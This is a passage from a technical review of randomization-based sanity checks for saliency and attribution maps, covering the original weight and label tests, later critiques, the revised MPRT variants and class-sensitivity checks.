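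Adebayo and colleagues give $w/2$ where the calculation above has $w$, because their integral contains an extra $\alpha$. Completeness requires the scores in the example to add up to the model's output, −1, and they do. With $w/2$ they would add up to −1/2. The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

Each pair of Integrated Gradients scores is exactly right for its own model, so the absolute values can correlate highly even when the method has no fault. This is one source of the later disputes about the test.

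To see how much the input alone contributes, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network, multiplied the same picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and compared the products. The picture's structure dominated the products, especially in sparse pictures such as MNIST digits. Most of an MNIST picture is background with the value zero, and a zero pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. When pixels are ranked by absolute score, the background is at the bottom of both rankings and the strokes of the digit are at the top, so the rankings agree. When the ranking keeps the signs, the background falls in the middle, between strokes with positive scores and strokes with negative ones, and the random weights determine which strokes are positive and which are negative.

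Another reviewer of the work by Adebayo and colleagues thought the special role of zero was the real problem with these methods. A black pixel means there is no ink in a picture of a digit, but black is just another colour in a photograph. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map whatever the weights are. They warn that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

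### Why random weights still produce edges

Multiplication by the input cannot explain why a plain gradient map, or one from guided backpropagation, may show outlines on an untrained network. The reason lies in which units are active, as in the one-layer network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed. If its filter has the weights $w_{kl}$, the gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

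where $a$ is 1 for a unit that is active and 0 for one that is not. The gradient at a pixel is thus the sum of those filter weights whose units are active.

The effect appears even in a single row of pixels. Suppose the brightness values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, and the row continues unchanged at both ends. Each unit adds its own pixel to twice the pixel on its left, then subtracts twice the pixel on its right. Away from the edge, units on the dark side receive 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and units on the bright side receive 4 + 8 − 8 = 4, so they are all active. The two units next to the edge receive −5 and −2, so they are inactive. The gradients along the row are 1, 1, −1, −2, 2, 3, 1, 1. They are 1 except around the edge, even though the three weights are arbitrary.

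A filter can mark some edges and miss others. If the weights are −1 for the unit's own pixel, −1 for the left pixel and 3 for the right, all units stay active in this row and the gradient is 1 throughout. The same filter marks an edge where the brightness falls from 4 to 1. A real network has many filters, so some will probably respond to any given edge, but Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle may hold for networks with many layers. A third objection from the reviews is that a network with one such filter is a kind of edge detector, so outlines explain it correctly.

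### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights can't classify anything, so it differs from the trained one in nearly every respect. The label test makes a narrower comparison. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, and trained the same architecture until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures. The shapes no longer predict the labels, so the network can reach that accuracy only by memorizing each picture's label. On new pictures it does no better than guessing.

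The high training accuracy matters because, if training had stopped early, the weights might still have been close to their random starting values, and the label test would mostly have repeated the weight test. At 95% accuracy, the network has learned a great deal, but nothing about how a digit's shape relates to its name.

They then computed maps for the same test pictures on both networks. They did this only for the small networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient maps and their SmoothGrad averages changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more scattered patches.

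For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, many scores changed sign but the digit remained clearly visible, even though the network trained on shuffled labels had not learned to recognize digits. Adebayo and colleagues note that an analyst who saw only this network's maps could take them for legitimate explanations.

Guided backpropagation also did worse than the gradient in the label test, but the evidence is weaker than in the weight test. Its maps visibly changed, but Adebayo and colleagues count the result against the method because the maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit and would have looked plausible to a viewer. That judgement relies partly on visual inspection, which the tests were meant to replace. The label test also assumes that a model uses different features to memorize a picture than to recognize its class, and a reviewer doubted that this is always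 true.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) says that only two of the tested methods fully passed the checks. This is consistent with the original paper, which reports that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For the methods that multiply by the input, it reports that visual inspection and numerical measures gave conflicting results.

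### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues interpret each failure in terms of the tasks the map might be used for. Every attribution method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. A method is unsuitable for any task in which one of those changes matters. For the weight test, the main such task is debugging.

They illustrate the label test with CT scans. If someone assigned the diagnoses at random, retrained the model and got the same maps, the maps could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. They also rule out using a failing method to find outliers in the data.

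A method that fails the tests may still reveal something nontrivial about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which a convolutional network with random initial weights, trained on a single image, could remove noise or fill in missing parts. They present the tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation and explicitly not as "a verdict on existing methods".

Later researchers have often treated the randomization tests as a final judgment on a method anyway. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* objects to making weight randomization a primary criterion for choosing or discarding methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revisit the weight randomization test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

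### Object detectors and game-playing agents

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names the object's class, so there is more to explain than in a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to explanations of the class and of the box's coordinates. For the weight test, they used Faster R-CNN, SSD and the newer EfficientDet-D0, all trained on photographs of everyday scenes. They explained each detector's predictions with guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both.

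They scored the maps by eye on 15 randomly chosen detections. A map from a randomized detector lost points if it looked like the output of an edge detector, highlighted only the object in question, or contained artifacts such as a checkerboard pattern. It gained points if it spread over several objects or differed from the original in texture or intensity range. The highest possible score was 7.

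| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions scored the same as the originals. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. That holds for the first two rows, but on Faster R-CNN the attribution method made a large difference.

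Guided backpropagation gets a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because it is identical to the gradient method there. The two methods differ only in how they treat ReLU units, and this detector has none. The perfect score is therefore not evidence against the flaw in guided backpropagation.

SSIM was misleading on Faster R-CNN. With guided backpropagation, the randomized detector produced a checkerboard that shifted across the picture, and the maps scored as fairly similar because the pattern was similar. Padmanabhan and colleagues interpret these results inconsistently, writing in one place that every method passes the weight test because the maps changed, and elsewhere that Faster R-CNN fails it. Without a threshold for how much change is enough, the same maps can support either statement.

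For the label test, they trained a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris, with random class labels and noise added to the box positions. No method failed, but for some objects only the intensity and texture of the map changed, so they recommended separate checks for each class. A change in intensity alone is weak evidence, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change how the pixels rank.

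*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes a weight-randomization test on agents trained to play video games, using 1,000 states per game. The attribution methods were LIME and two others that hide parts of the screen and measure how the agent responds. The similarity score was the higher of two values, one for the original map and one for its inverse, so a map that only flipped sign after randomization counted as unchanged.

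### Vision transformers

Most recent image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention layers to compute how much each patch should draw on the others. This allows new attribution methods, such as attention rollout, which traces the attention weights back through the layers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the cascade on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and on two convolutional networks. The table gives the average similarity over 565 photographs between the original map and the map after the last step. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation of absolute values, and the second is the outline measure.

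| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LRP (the rule with $\epsilon$) | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| Attention rollout | not tested | not tested | 0.12 / 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | constant map | 0.25 / 0.86 |
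| SHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

The pattern from 2018 largely holds on all three models. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps mostly have close to zero similarity to the original maps, while Integrated Gradients and LRP retain some. However, the normalization layers and a large part of ViT-B/16's attention layers kept their learned values, which may account for some of the remaining similarity.

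LIME and SHAP have outline scores near 0.87 because both assign scores to patches of similar pixels, and the patch boundaries come from the photograph, not the predictor. On the randomized ResNet-50, hiding patches no longer affected the output, so both methods gave every patch the same score, which is the correct explanation for a network that ignores its input.

The highest rank correlation on ViT-B/16 was 0.45, for a variant of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* investigates this result by recasting the variant as a game in which players choose paths backward through the network. The map records only where the paths end. When the team compared the full distributions of paths before and after randomization, they differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks. So the method's internal calculation did respond to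 the weights, but this response was lost in reducing it to one score per pixel. The team accepts that the map itself still fails.

Some papers use more lenient criteria for passing the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports rank correlations for HiT, a transformer designed to explain itself patch by patch, and treats values below 0.5 as evidence of large changes. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) relies on pictures showing that randomizing the attention layers destroys the maps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a test that resets ten randomly chosen layers and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a completely reversed map counts as unchanged.

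The choice of measure matters even more for smooth maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives results for six methods on a small vision transformer with fully randomized weights. For the method built into the model, the maps before and after randomization had a rank correlation of −0.16, and their top tenth of patches overlapped by 11%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, which alone would look like a clear failure, but cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are nearly flat and positive. For example, the maps (1.01, 1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00, 1.01) rank their features in opposite orders and have a cosine similarity of 0.9999.

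*qZACH-ViT* also names Integrated Gradients as the method most clearly sensitive to the weights on all four of its measures. The reported numbers don't support this. The top patches of Integrated Gradients overlapped by 22.5%, more than for four of the other five methods.

New methods can still fail the weight randomization test outright. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, which splits a network into parts with only non-negative weights. When the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, SplitLRP's maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The paper attributes this to values that grow explosively as they pass back through the non-negative weights.

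All of these are weight tests, probably because retraining a large transformer for the label test would cost so much.

### Language models

Recent studies of language models have applied the comparison with random weights to other kinds of explanation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few units from a very large set, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. To score a unit, a separate language model describes it from texts that activate it, then uses the description to judge where the unit is active in other texts.

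Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. The scores for trained and random weights were similar in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest. A control model, which received fresh random noise in place of each word, scored near chance.

The descriptions of the random models may have been accurate, since many units in those models responded to one particular word, which is easy to describe and predict. In the trained models, units in later layers were less tied to single words, but this does not raise the score. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. The original weight test compares two explanations of the same input, whereas their test compares two average quality scores, which could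 match even if the explanations had nothing in common.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the weight test in a debate about systems that describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. It argues that such a description should get credit for correctly predicting how the model would behave under intervention, regardless of how convincing it sounds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses random networks as a general statistical tool. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They found apparent brain activity related to emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper does something similar with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated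 with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations with some success. The usual correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network's activations carry information about which words a sentence contains.

The proposed remedy is to treat the random network as a null hypothesis and accept a finding only if it is stronger in the trained network than in randomized ones. Testers could also reset a single block or use a partly trained model, depending on what they want to rule out. For attribution maps, testers could compare a similarity score with the range of scores from many randomized copies, instead of judging by intuition whether a correlation of 0.45 is high or low.

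## Disputes over the randomization tests and revised versions

Almost everyone accepts the idea behind the weight randomization test, that a map explaining a model should depend on the model's weights. Critics question whether a high similarity score between maps made before and after randomization shows that a method's maps don't depend on them. The dispute began with a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, defended that method the same year in a reply whose title adds *A Note about* to the workshop paper's title.

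### Signs and empty pixels

Sundararajan and Taly looked only at Integrated Gradients on MNIST digits. They attributed the high similarity to the workshop paper taking absolute values and including pixels that score zero on any network. With a black baseline, these are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image.

A short calculation shows how much these pixels matter. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation in a large map is about

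$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2} .$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are zero. Two maps that agree only on where the background is would look almost identical.

Sundararajan and Taly then randomized a small convolutional network from the top down and averaged the correlation over 50 digits. With absolute values and all pixels, it stayed high. When they kept the absolute values but dropped the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. With signed values and all pixels, it went to zero.

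The correlation of 0.4 isn't evidence of any remaining similarity, because multiplying digits by two unrelated random vectors also gave an average correlation of 0.42. A method whose gradients have changed completely would therefore score 0.42 on this measure.

In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues added the signed correlation but kept their point that the pictures can mislead. Sundararajan and Taly partly agree, writing that people use the pictures rather than the numbers. They suggest showing positive and negative scores separately, and they say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy. This leaves little to dispute about Integrated Gradients. Its scores depend on the weights, and the usual absolute-value heatmap hides this.

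Keeping the signs doesn't suit every method, though. Hedström and colleagues keep them for most methods but take absolute values for SmoothGrad and for maps of the gradient's size, where they think the sign doesn't indicate importance. For Grad-CAM, they use only positive values. These choices are sensible, but they make the test slightly different for different methods.

### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the maps for a trained and a random network can look similar even when the attribution method is correct. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network should use it and a random network may respond to it too. Correct maps for both networks would then highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld extend this objection to ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

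They put the objection in terms of a causal graph with four variables: the task $T$, the picture $X$, the choice $M$ between a trained and a random model, and the map $S$. The picture and the model both affect the map. The task affects the picture, and it also affects the model, because the trained model learned that task. This leaves an indirect path from $M$ to $S$ that runs back through $T$ and then through $X$. To close it, Yona and Greenfeld average over tasks:

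$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

The causal argument is weaker than it looks, because the test compares two models on the same picture, and holding $X$ fixed already blocks the indirect path. The task matters simply because each task produces a different trained model. Training may change the map a lot for one task and very little for another.

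The experiments support that point well without the graph. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a model has to use one part of the image, then compared the plain gradient with guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test.

- They deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST digits and trained a model to tell whole digits from cut ones. On whole digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this model and a random one.
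- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One model learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps from both methods highlighted whichever object the model had to use.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, with only the espresso determining the label. After further training on such pairs, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network, and of the same network before the extra training, highlighted both photographs.

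These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores, but the differences are clearly visible. The results are much less useful to someone who wants to debug an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because the original result on that kind of model still stands. The single-object argument only partly explains that original result, since it shows why two maps might highlight the same bird but not why they should be almost the same inside the bird.

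Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, since both methods they examined pass once the tasks are varied. They would rather ask which method works better for a particular task.

### Images and text

The type of data may matter as well as the task. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized an Inception network for photographs and a BERT model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients for both, with and without multiplying by the input.

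Without the multiplication, the maps for photographs looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM was about half that of the full version. For text, the maps changed quickly with or without it, and the median cosine similarity between the maps before and after randomization was close to zero.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the scores are presented. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients scores every number in the list. Nobody can interpret these scores separately, so the researchers add them up to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and the lists, unlike a picture of a bird, have no visible outline that could survive the randomization.

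But they used SSIM for photographs and cosine similarity for text, so part of the contrast may come from the measures. The Spearman correlations in their appendix suggest that it does. For photographs, the correlation falls to about zero after the first randomized layer, with or without the multiplication. The median for text is also close to zero, although the text results vary more.

The same study suggests that randomizing a network can make the attribution method itself less accurate. When the top blocks of Inception were randomized, the infidelity of the full Integrated Gradients maps (the error in predicting how the output responds to altered inputs) rose from about 3 to more than 1,200. Randomizing one more group of blocks raised it above 12 million. Larger outputs may explain some of this increase, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues think that randomization makes the network less smooth,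 so the usual number of steps no longer approximates the integral well. If so, a map may change partly because the method has become inaccurate, and that change would help the method pass the test.

### Two rankings that disagree

The most far-reaching criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They tested the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They ranked the methods in two ways, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

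One ranking came from randomizing the layers from the top down and measuring SSIM. The other came from replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions in a map with blurred copies, one after another, and recording how fast the model's confidence fell. A faster fall suggests that the model relies on the regions with high scores.

The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. Guided backpropagation did badly in the randomization test, as it had in 2018, but it and several LRP variants clearly beat the three gradient-based methods in the blurring test. Several members of the team, including Binder, had introduced LRP and so had a stake in the outcome.

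When the two tests conflict, Binder and colleagues mostly favour blurring. They argue that it tests the trained model people use, whereas randomization produces a model nobody would deploy. They admit that blurred pictures are also unnatural and that altering pictures in other ways gives different results. Blurring sharp edges also probably lowers any classifier's confidence, which would favour a method that simply finds edges.

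*qZACH-ViT* resolves a similar conflict the other way. Two of its methods did well in tests that altered the input, but their maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity close to 1, so the paper treats the good scores with caution. Neither test is reliable enough to settle the conflict alone, and a ranking based on only one deserves little confidence.

### Why noise scores well

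Binder and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting the randomization ranking, and one of them concerns the score. SSIM contains the covariance between two windows in its numerator. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2},$$

which is close to zero because $c_2$ is small. A method that returned unrelated random numbers each time would therefore get close to the best possible score. They prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error, so switching to another common measure does not help.

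Noise can also improve the score of a method that is otherwise insensitive to the model. Suppose each map is a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the weights, plus independent noise with $v$ times the variance of the pattern. The correlation between two such maps is $1/(1+v)$. This is 1 without noise, which is a clear failure, but falls to 0.1 when $v = 9$, which most testers would call a pass.

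Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise because they change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. This resemblance could explain why gradient methods get the best scores. Unlike a random number generator, however, a gradient method produces the same map each time it is run on the same network and input, so the map's speckle does come from the weights. Rerunning a method on the unchanged model would therefore identify one that outputs random numbers, and it takes almost no compute. It would not show whether the gradient's speckle contains useful information.

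The conference version of the paper by Binder and colleagues adds a warning that developers who tune an attribution method while watching its randomization score may end up choosing noisier settings. Some researchers have designed methods with the checks in mind. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute a map for every possible label and remove pixels that are less relevant to the chosen label than to another. This adds no noise, and comparing labels is reasonable in its own right, but passing the checks is weaker evidence when a method was designed to pass them.

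Scaling affects the score too. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to fit between −1 and 1. Binder and colleagues object that this lets a single extreme pixel set the scale for the whole map. They divide by the root mean square of all the scores instead:

$$\tilde{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} R_j^2}}$$

Rank correlation is the same either way, but SSIM is not, because its constants have a fixed size.

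### What random top layers leave in place

The other reason is that cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. The network is then $g(\phi(x), \theta)$, where $\phi$ is the part with learned weights and $\theta$ are the random weights above it. If changing a pixel doesn't change $\phi(x)$, it can't change the network's output either, whatever $\theta$ is. A correct map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, so the two maps should share some structure.

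Binder and colleagues randomized the top layers of a VGG-16 network five times and explained its outputs with LRP. The explanations still highlighted the outline of a fish and the edges of a golf ball, and still assigned little relevance to a lake surface and grass. The layers below the randomized ones already responded weakly to the lake and the grass.

They also argue that strongly active units keep their influence when the weights above them are random. Take one unit in the first random layer, with $n_L$ large inputs and $n_S$ small ones, where every large input is at least $K$ times every small one. Draw the weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small inputs contribute at least as much is no more than

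$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

This is about 3% for groups of equal size and $K = 10$, and about 6% with four times as many small inputs. So the regions that excite the lower layers will probably dominate the map, at least if the comparison uses absolute values. The proof covers a single unit, and the evidence for whole networks is experimental.

Skip connections in a ResNet preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, which is correct for a model that hardly changed. The part of the map that passed through the random weights did change, but it was small. A tester should therefore check that the model's output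 has changed before counting an unchanged map as a failure.

*GeoXplain* (2026) found that Aurora, a weather forecasting model, shows a pattern that fits this account. As the team randomized Aurora's layers from the output back to the input, the attribution maps grew steadily less similar to the originals, but collapsed completely only once the layers that first encode the weather data were also randomized.

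However, leftover layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even on a fully random network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a better explanation. In a layer with random weights, a unit is active when its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. Guided backpropagation and one variant of LRP discard negative terms during the backward pass, so they add up these vectors with positive coefficients only. The components perpendicular to the input cancel, and the sum points roughly along the input. For one hidden layer with many units, and weights equally likely to point in any direction, Zheng and colleagues prove that the map is approximately the input.

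The failure still matters despite this explanation, because if the map of a random network is roughly a copy of the picture, a map that looks like the picture is poor evidence of what a trained network has learned. Zheng and colleagues do show that the methods react to some changes in the weights. The maps lost much of their content when the researchers set most weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomizing them.

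They also dispute the role of large activations. Using a trained VGG-16, they traced maps back from only the strongest 10% of active units in a layer, and then from only the weakest 10%. The two kinds of map differed when they started from low layers but not from high layers. This is some evidence against Binder and colleagues' claim, although that claim is about random layers and this network was trained.

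### Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the original test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), by proposing two variants. They accept most of the earlier criticisms, and their team overlaps with that of Binder and colleagues.

Smooth MPRT deals with noise by averaging it away before comparing the maps. The tester makes $N$ copies of the input with random noise $\eta_i$ added, computes a map for each copy on both models, and compares the two averages:

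$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x+\eta_i; f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x+\eta_i; \hat{f}_l)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $\hat{f}_l$ is the model randomized as far as layer $l$, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure (SSIM in the experiments). A low value is good, as in the original test. The results stabilized at about $N = 50$.

Averaging out this noise made the gradient-based methods look worse, because their maps before and after randomization became more alike. It barely affected guided backpropagation or the LRP variant that keeps only positive contributions. The largest gap between methods shrank by about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise explains a small part of why the methods score so differently.

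Hedström and colleagues randomized the layers from the bottom up in these experiments, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. In a separate comparison of bottom-up and top-down randomization, the accuracy of both networks fell to chance as soon as one layer was randomized, in either order. The maps changed faster from the bottom up, including those from guided backpropagation, which had hardly changed from the top down. The ranking of the methods was nearly the same in both orders.

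Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel at all. The tester sorts the scores of a map into $B$ bins, computes the share $p_i$ of scores in each bin, and takes the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins:

$$\xi(R) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{R}) - \xi(R)}{\xi(R)}$$

$R$ is the original map and $\hat{R}$ is the map after full randomization. For example, if eight scores fall into four bins as 5, 1, 1, 1 before randomization and 2, 2, 2, 2 after, the entropy rises from 1.07 to 1.39 and $q_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.29. A higher value is better, on the reasoning that a random model has less certain outputs, so its explanation should be less orderly. The test needs only two maps per input, and the order of the layers no longer matters.

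The new score changed the rankings. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet pictures, and on a small network with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result, but no method was best in every setting. Hedström and colleagues also included random numbers as a control, and these ranked lower than under the original test, as they should. In some settings, though, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly lower than the random numbers.

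It is hard to say which ranking to believe, because entropy also has a flaw. It depends only on how many scores fall into each bin, not on where they are in the image. In the linear example from the previous section, the gradient correctly changed from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), but both maps contain the same numbers, so $q_{\text{eff}}$ is zero, the score for no change.

The assumption that entropy should rise can also fail. LIME correctly gave a constant map for the randomized ResNet-50. All the scores in such a map would fall into one bin, so the entropy would be zero and $q_{\text{eff}}$ would be −1, the worst possible value.

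Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the three tests are. They call a test reliable if its scores and rankings stay the same when the input or the model changes slightly, but change when the input or the model is altered severely. The table shows their results averaged over four groups of attribution methods, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Data and network | Original MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
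|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Efficient MPRT is clearly more reliable than the original MPRT and Smooth MPRT on MNIST, but the three are nearly equal on ImageNet. Even a perfectly reliable test can be invalid if it consistently measures the wrong thing.

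The revised tests require new choices. Smooth MPRT needs about 50 times as many maps as the original test, and the tester has to choose how much noise to add. It also makes the gradient harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad, which already averages over noisy copies of the input. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness may be a real property of a method, in which case removing it means testing something other than what people will use. Efficient MPRT depends on the number of bins, which they set to 100 because that worked well in practice, after the standard statistical rules gave inconsistent results. They also suspect that the size of the object in the picture affects the score.

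### Reading a failure and a pass

Binder and colleagues keep the original idea but would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects the map at all, not to rank methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues apply this reading and conclude that every method they tested passes, including guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had found to fail. The disagreement is partly due to the lack of an agreed threshold for how much the map must change for a method to pass. A rule that accepts any change would fail little besides edge detectors.

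Failing the test is still informative when the maps barely change but the model's output clearly does. SplitLRP, whose maps were nearly unchanged, is a useful test case. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. Some similarity was to be expected because only the top three layers were randomized. But those layers determine which of the detected patterns count as evidence for which class. The maps apparently carry almost no information about this, so they would be poor at explaining why the model confused two classes. They might still show which patterns the lower layers detect.

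Passing a randomization test shows that the model's weights influence the attribution map in some way. A correlation of 0.1 after randomization is better than one of 0.3 only if both methods would have the same correlation when the gradients are unrelated. Methods that multiply by the input do not meet this condition. A careful tester would first calculate each method's correlation for unrelated gradients, as Sundararajan and Taly did when they found a value of 0.42.

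Recent surveys cover only part of this debate. Sarpong and Commey still present the failure of guided backpropagation as the best-known finding, but note that a method can pass the test and remain uninformative. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the test as a measure of fidelity and mentions that layers can be randomized from the top down or the bottom up. This choice alone can determine whether guided backpropagation's attributions appear to change, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the layer order, the similarity measure and the treatment of signs.

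## Changing the class, the random seed or the input slightly

Randomizing a network's weights destroys everything it has learned. Other checks keep the trained predictor and change something smaller, such as the class to explain, the random seed, the way the network computes its function, or the input. A correct map has to change in some of these checks and stay the same in others. An edge detector passes every check that requires the map to stay the same, so passing those means little unless the method also passes some that require the map to change.

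### Asking about another class

A classifier computes a score for every class, and most attribution methods can explain any of these scores. To check target sensitivity, the tester uses the same picture and network to compute one map for the predicted class and one for another class, then measures how much the maps differ. This test leaves the trained network unchanged, so the objections to testing on random networks don't apply.

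Arrighi and colleagues draw the second class at random and compare the two maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), where lower is better. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average SSIM was below 0.01. Testers can also compare the maps by scaling both to the same range and adding up the absolute differences.

How different the maps should be depends on the classes. Correct maps for "wolf" and "husky" might both highlight the fur. Ignoring the signs can also make a correct method seem to fail. If a model gives one class the probability $p$ and the only other class $1-p$, the two gradients are opposites, so their absolute values are identical.

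### How a backward pass loses the class

Some methods produce almost the same map for every class, and Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved why in *When Explanations Lie*. Using a variant of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, they made two maps of one photograph, one for the class Persian cat and one for King Charles spaniel. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the maps differed by only 0.0004.

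This variant follows the rule

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+}\,R_j ,$$

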